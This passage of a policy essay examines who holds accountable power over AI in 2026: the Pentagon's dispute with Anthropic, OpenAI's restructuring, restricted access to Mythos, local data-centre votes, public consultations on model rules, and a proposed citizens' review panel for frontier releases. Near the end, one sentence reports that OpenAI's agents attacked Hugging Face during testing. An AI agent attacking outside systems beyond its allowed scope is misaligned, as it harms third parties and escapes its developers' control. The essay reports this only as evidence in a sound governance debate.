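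Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The company published a long safety report, and the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known about them, without helping attackers in the meantime. Outsiders could therefore learn a fair amount about what Mythos could do, but much less about why some organisations had access and others did not.

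The American government wanted access too. According to Lin's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making Mythos available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed opportunities to collaborate. Around that time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. So one part of the department was using Anthropic's most capable model while the department's leadership insisted that the company was a security risk. The government gave the court no evidence to explain this.

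By the middle of the year, critics such as Andy Konwinski and the Stimson Center were objecting that AI developers had begun to govern their technology themselves. The objection is fair, since Anthropic was using its own discretion over everyone else in Project Glasswing while resisting in court an official's discretion over a private company.

In June, a secret Commerce Department order took away Anthropic's power to decide who could use its newest models, but it gave the public no more say. The public also knew less about the reasons for the order than about the reasons for Anthropic's own restriction, which the company had explained when announcing it.

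Publishing the criteria, allowing appeals and setting an end date would not have hindered efforts to prevent misuse here, since none of these would tell an attacker how to exploit a flaw. Some recipients might not want attackers to know they have access, but an independent appeals body could see their names in confidence.

### Who had to answer for the decision

The cases differ in who held the power to decide and who could make them explain themselves.

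| | Claude and the Pentagon | OpenAI's restructuring | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The defence secretary, with the president's support | OpenAI, after negotiating with two attorneys general | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department for about two weeks in June |
| Who could demand reasons | Courts and congressional committees | The attorneys general | No outside body had a clear right to reasons for the choice of recipients |
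| Who could change the decision | Courts, or Congress by passing a law | The attorneys general, by going to court | Anthropic, and federal officials if they intervened |
| Aim set against public control | National security | Raising capital | Preventing misuse |

OpenAI's case comes closest to democratic accountability in Bovens's sense, even though the negotiations were private and the critics got only part of what they wanted. Elected officials with a duty to the public could question the company, reject its plan and take it to court. They obtained real changes, and OpenAI still raised its money, so the need for capital was a poor reason to avoid oversight. In the Pentagon's case, the courts made officials give reasons, and one judge found them to be a pretext, but the process has taken nine months and is not over. Some military decisions cannot wait that long, but this one could have,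 since the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude from its systems.

The public had the least control over Mythos, where the case for acting quickly and keeping some details secret was also the strongest. The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI only because it had started as a charity. Anthropic and Google did not, so OpenAI's example would be hard to repeat with either company. Unless legislators create a similar power over other developers, elected officials' ability to question a company about its most important decisions will depend partly on how its founders incorporated it.

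## Trials of direct public say over AI

Americans have direct, binding power over the data centres that AI runs on, because local voters and councils decide what companies may build in their area. They used this power often in 2026. Attempts to give the public a say over AI models have been much smaller, and a company or a legislature has kept the final decision.

### Local votes on data centres

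Voters went against data centres on 40 of the 41 local measures they decided on 3 November, but many of those measures stopped short of a ban. Five of the 41 were full bans and 12 were partial ones, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Three in Maine imposed six-month pauses, and two in Illinois only expressed an opinion. Others set zoning rules or required a public vote on projects above a certain size. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

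Monterey Park, a Californian city of about 62,000 people, had already passed a permanent ban on data centres in June. The vote was 10,321 to 1,362, and only another citywide vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban could only stop later projects, because the company behind the proposed data centre had withdrawn its application in April, as Bisnow's *SoCal City Decisively Passes First-In-Nation Data Center Ban* reports. Months of local opposition may have led to the withdrawal.

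In Janesville, Wisconsin, about 63% of voters approved a rule requiring voter approval for any plan worth more than $450 million at a former General Motors plant. A data-centre proposal for the site had already failed before the vote. Business groups objected that the land has been vacant for two decades and needs a $30 million clean-up, and that the rule will also deter investors in factories and housing (Schulz (2026), in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). The $450 million threshold partly answers this objection, since most factories and housing schemes cost less.

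Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception in November, when its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The measure would not have banned anything or affected the data centre a developer was already building there, so its defeat is poor evidence that residents support data centres. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the mayor called the requirements too expensive for a small city, while the measure's supporters said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat.

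Electing different officials gives residents less control than a binding ballot measure. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member up for re-election who had supported a local data centre, but the project is going ahead for now (The New Republic's *It Takes a Village*).

National counts suggest that opposition to data centres often has some effect. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) put the second-quarter figure at 45 projects worth $68 billion. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in June that local groups oppose some 1,500 planned data centres. If no project was counted in both quarters, the 120 blocked or delayed projects equal about 8% of those 1,500. This is not a success rate, because many of the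 1,500 are still undecided and a short delay counts as much as a cancellation. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the projects that councils approved.

By July, more than 100 localities had paused data center construction without a public vote, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Some acted before anyone had proposed a project. Independence County, Arkansas, for example, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply (Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

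New York was the first state to impose its own pause on large data centres. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that the pause will last up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when a state agency finishes an environmental study, so officials control how long it lasts. Pennsylvania instead gave local governments a veto by making their consent a condition of state permits (McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026).

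### Jobs and electricity bills

The main economic objection to moratoria is that towns give up investment, tax revenue and jobs when they refuse a data centre. NetChoice's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium Would Shut Out the Communities* says that a typical data centre brings $750 million in initial investment, nearly 1,800 construction jobs and 300 permanent ones. NetChoice is a trade group for technology companies, so these figures are probably generous. Even so, they imply $2.5 million of investment for each permanent job, which suggests that a town would gain more from taxes than from jobs.

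Estimates differ on how much data centres have raised electricity costs. In the PJM grid region, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres, or roughly $120 per person if customers pay all of it. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) attributes about half to other causes, such as the retirement of power plants. It also objects that a moratorium would not add generators or speed up permits for transmission lines. That is true, but a pause can stop demand from growing while others build them.

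Data centres can also lower bills, because more customers share the fixed costs of the grid. The Cato Institute (2026) makes this argument but accepts that the effect may not last if demand outpaces supply. Research by Ryu and Hiatt, summarised in a briefing for the Utah Legislature, found that doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a rise of only 0.65% in residential prices, or about $1 on a monthly bill of $150. They found no significant link for investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of Americans. These estimates are based on data-centre growth from 2015 to 2025 and may understate the effect of the much larger projects now planned.

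A local vote is a weak way to control electricity prices. If a town in the PJM region refuses a data centre and the developer builds it in the next county, the town's residents avoid the noise but still pay the regional price for power.

### Control over buildings and control over models

Local votes govern land, water and power, but they do not affect how a company trains a model or who can use it. People in Monterey Park use the same AI models as everyone else. Companies can also build elsewhere. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, but Superior's council has no authority over Hermantown. Brookings therefore expects that local pauses will not slow data centre construction nationally.

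Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, so the public would gain leverage if enough places refused to host it. Such refusals are plausible, since seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, according to Gallup figures in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would use this leverage by pausing AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The bill has gained little support, partly because members of both parties fear falling behind China.

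A city cannot make that bargain alone. It can ask a developer to pay for a substation or publish its water use, but it has no staff to test a frontier model and no authority to enforce a promise about one. Many residents may not want the bargain either. Brookings notes that some opponents of data centres worry about AI taking jobs and the power of large technology companies, but the most common concerns are the environment, costs and having a huge facility nearby. A vote against a data centre does not show which of these concerns motivated the voter.

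### Public input into the rules for models

Several projects have asked the public about the models themselves:

| Project | Participants | Selection | Method | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Sample balanced by age, gender, income and region | Writing short statements and voting on them | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's survey on model behaviour, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Paid survey participants | Ranking alternative answers from a model | OpenAI |
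| Taiwan's assembly on online information, 2024 | 447 citizens | Random text messages, then a balanced draw from volunteers | Online discussion in small groups | Taiwan's legislature |
| Stanford's forum on AI agents, 2025 | About 500 people in the US and India | Samples from both countries | Briefings, small groups and questions to experts | The companies that took part |

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's through a website called Polis. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, and turned those with broad support into 75 principles. About half of these overlapped with Anthropic's own. A small model trained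 on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in tests.

The method worked well for finding agreement but left out the questions that divided people. Participants fell into two groups. One wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights and the other preferred individual liberty, but neither view entered the constitution. This seriously limits the method as a form of public control, because elections and legislatures exist largely to settle such disagreements.

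The project also had little effect on the models that people use. The model trained on the public constitution was a research experiment. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said from the start that the results would not bind it. For its 2025 survey, it compared people's rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. It rejected one that would have allowed more political content tailored to individuals. That decision may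 have been wise, given the evidence on AI persuasion, but it shows that OpenAI treated the public's answers as advice.

Company consultations like these can improve a model and require little from participants. But both companies asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release a model or how fast to develop the next one. In Bovens's terms, the participants could express a judgement but not demand reasons or impose consequences.

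### Assemblies with governments and several companies

Taiwan came closer to public control because its assembly advised a government that could propose a law. In March 2024, the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected volunteers who together reflected the population. They discussed how to protect the public from false information online, including scam adverts that used AI to imitate celebrities. They strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for adverts. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required this verification and could make platforms share liability for victims' losses.

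The order of events does not prove that the assembly caused the law, since fraud was already a major political issue and legislators might have acted anyway. The assembly probably helped the ministry show, when platforms resisted stricter rules, that the public supported them. It had that influence partly because its question was narrow and a sympathetic ministry was ready to use the answer.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents in November 2025 with companies including Meta and Oracle. The lab uses deliberative polling, in which participants take a survey, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question experts, and then take a survey again. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. As they deliberated, they became open to some of the riskier tasks if users kept control, for example by approving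 an action before the agent completed it.

Learning which safeguard would change people's minds is more useful to a developer than learning from a poll that they are worried. But a change of opinion after deliberation does not prove that people judged better. Comparing participants with similar people who received no briefing can rule out news during the same period as the cause, but not a slanted briefing.

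Some governments involve organisations instead of randomly selected citizens. Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* reports that the Dominican Republic is writing an AI code of ethics with civil society groups and technologists, and that civil society and academics in Colombia are drafting a bill. These groups bring expertise and can keep pressing a government after a meeting ends. However, they represent people who are already organised, and it is not yet clear how much they will influence the final rules in either country.

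### AI as a mediator

Assemblies are expensive partly because skilled people have to run each small group. AI might make them cheaper. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in Science in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

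1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The system treats these predictions as votes and shows the group the winning statements.
4. Members criticise the statement they prefer, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. A virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, recruited to reflect the British population, produced similar results.

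The human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional training, which made the comparison easier for the machine. Group members also never talked to one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic, so a group could agree on a statement based on a false claim.

In a larger field test in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green, Kentucky, area proposed and voted on ideas for its future, casting over a million votes. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped to sort and summarise the results. At least 80% of voters agreed on more than half of the ideas. This shows that AI can help a local government handle far more contributions than its staff could read. But residents chose whether to take part, and an idea can be popular because nobody has to give anything up for it.

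Researchers are now testing other parts of the process. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with several examples. In one chapter, Sharoff argues that deliberation favours people who know the right vocabulary, and that AI could help others turn their experience into arguments. He warns that it could also add bias or false information. Veri and co-authors examine whether language models can hold a consistent view of the arguments in a discussion and weigh trade-offs as human deliberators do.

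The persuasion experiments raise a more serious concern. If an AI company supplied the mediator for a debate about AI regulation, a slight slant in the drafts could influence every group at once. Using models from rival developers and publishing all the drafts would make a slant easier to detect, unless the models shared it.

### Objections to citizen panels

People who accept an invitation to discuss AI for a weekend are unlikely to be typical. In Taiwan, 447 of the 200,000 people who received a text took part, though the ministry turned some volunteers away. To make the panel more representative, organisers can pay participants, cover childcare and balance the panel by attitudes to AI as well as by age and region. Ordinary votes have the same problem. In Monterey Park, 11,683 votes decided the matter for 62,000 people, some of whom were too young to vote or not citizens.

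A harder problem is that a panel of citizens lacks the expertise to determine whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Defenders of these panels reply that experts can estimate the danger while citizens decide how much is acceptable, much as a jury hears from forensic scientists before reaching a verdict. This works less well when experts disagree about the estimate, as they often do about misaligned AI. The panel then has to decide whom to believe, and whoever chooses the experts has a lot of influence.

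Deliberation is also slow compared with AI development. Recruiting an assembly can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model it was meant to discuss. Governments can recruit panels in advance to reduce the delay, or ask them about general rules that apply to many models.

A company that organises its own consultation chooses the question and can ignore the answer. Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and a company survey can be representative and transparent without being accountable. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) proposes that schools and public agencies, before signing a contract for AI, publish its main terms, give the people affected time to question them, and explain which concerns changed the final agreement. The same rule would improve company consultations, because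 participants could at least see what their advice had achieved.

### An illustration: a 45-day citizens' review

As an illustration, a panel of citizens could review each major frontier AI release within 45 days, the same period of access that a blocked Senate bill would have given an AI Safety Board. Nobody has tried this design, and it would need a new law.

A public agency would choose the panel's 100 members by lot from volunteers, and they would serve for a year. A much smaller panel could more easily reach an unusual verdict by chance. Suppose the informed public is evenly split on delaying a model, and a delay needs the votes of two-thirds of the panel. If members vote independently, a panel of 25 would vote for delay about 5% of the time, and a panel of 100 less than 0.05% of the time. Real members influence one another, so the risk would be higher for both.

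The review would follow a fixed timetable:

- In days 1–10, the developer hands over its safety tests, incident reports and release plan. Independent staff write a summary, and both the developer and its critics can attach corrections.
- In days 11–25, public evaluators test the model and answer the panel's written questions.
- In days 26–40, members hear witnesses over two long weekends. They choose half of the witnesses themselves.
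- In days 41–45, members vote in secret, and the agency publishes the verdict with reasons from both sides.

Panel members could use the model and demand any document relevant to its safety, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Three technical advisers with security clearance would read the withheld material and tell the panel whether the summary was fair.

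If at least 67 panel members voted for delay, the regulator would have to hold the release for up to 60 days while the developer fixed the problem. The regulator could overrule the panel only if it published its reasons, which a court could review. A simple majority could attach questions that the developer had to answer publicly. The panel would therefore meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

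Paying 100 people $300 a day for ten days costs $300,000 per review, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier model. The number of releases is a harder problem. If five developers each released four major models a year, the 20 reviews would take 900 days in total, so at least three panels would have to work at the same time. The law would need to exempt minor updates, which would give developers a reason to describe large changes as minor.

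Reviewing a model at release could also be too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any such panel would have met. It would help to start the review before the developer used the model widely inside the company, but the panel would have less evidence. The panel would also have no power over a foreign developer that published an open-weight model. If the best foreign open-weight models are about four months behind American models, a 45-day review would use up more than a third of American developers' lead in public releases, unless it ran alongside tests they would have done anyway.

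Panel members might also vote on their feelings about AI in general rather than on the model under review. Before giving a panel any power, a government could check for this cheaply by having two panels separately review the same model, and then a second model with a much worse safety record. If the panels reached opposite verdicts on the first model, or treated the two models alike, their decisions would be a poor basis for delaying a release.
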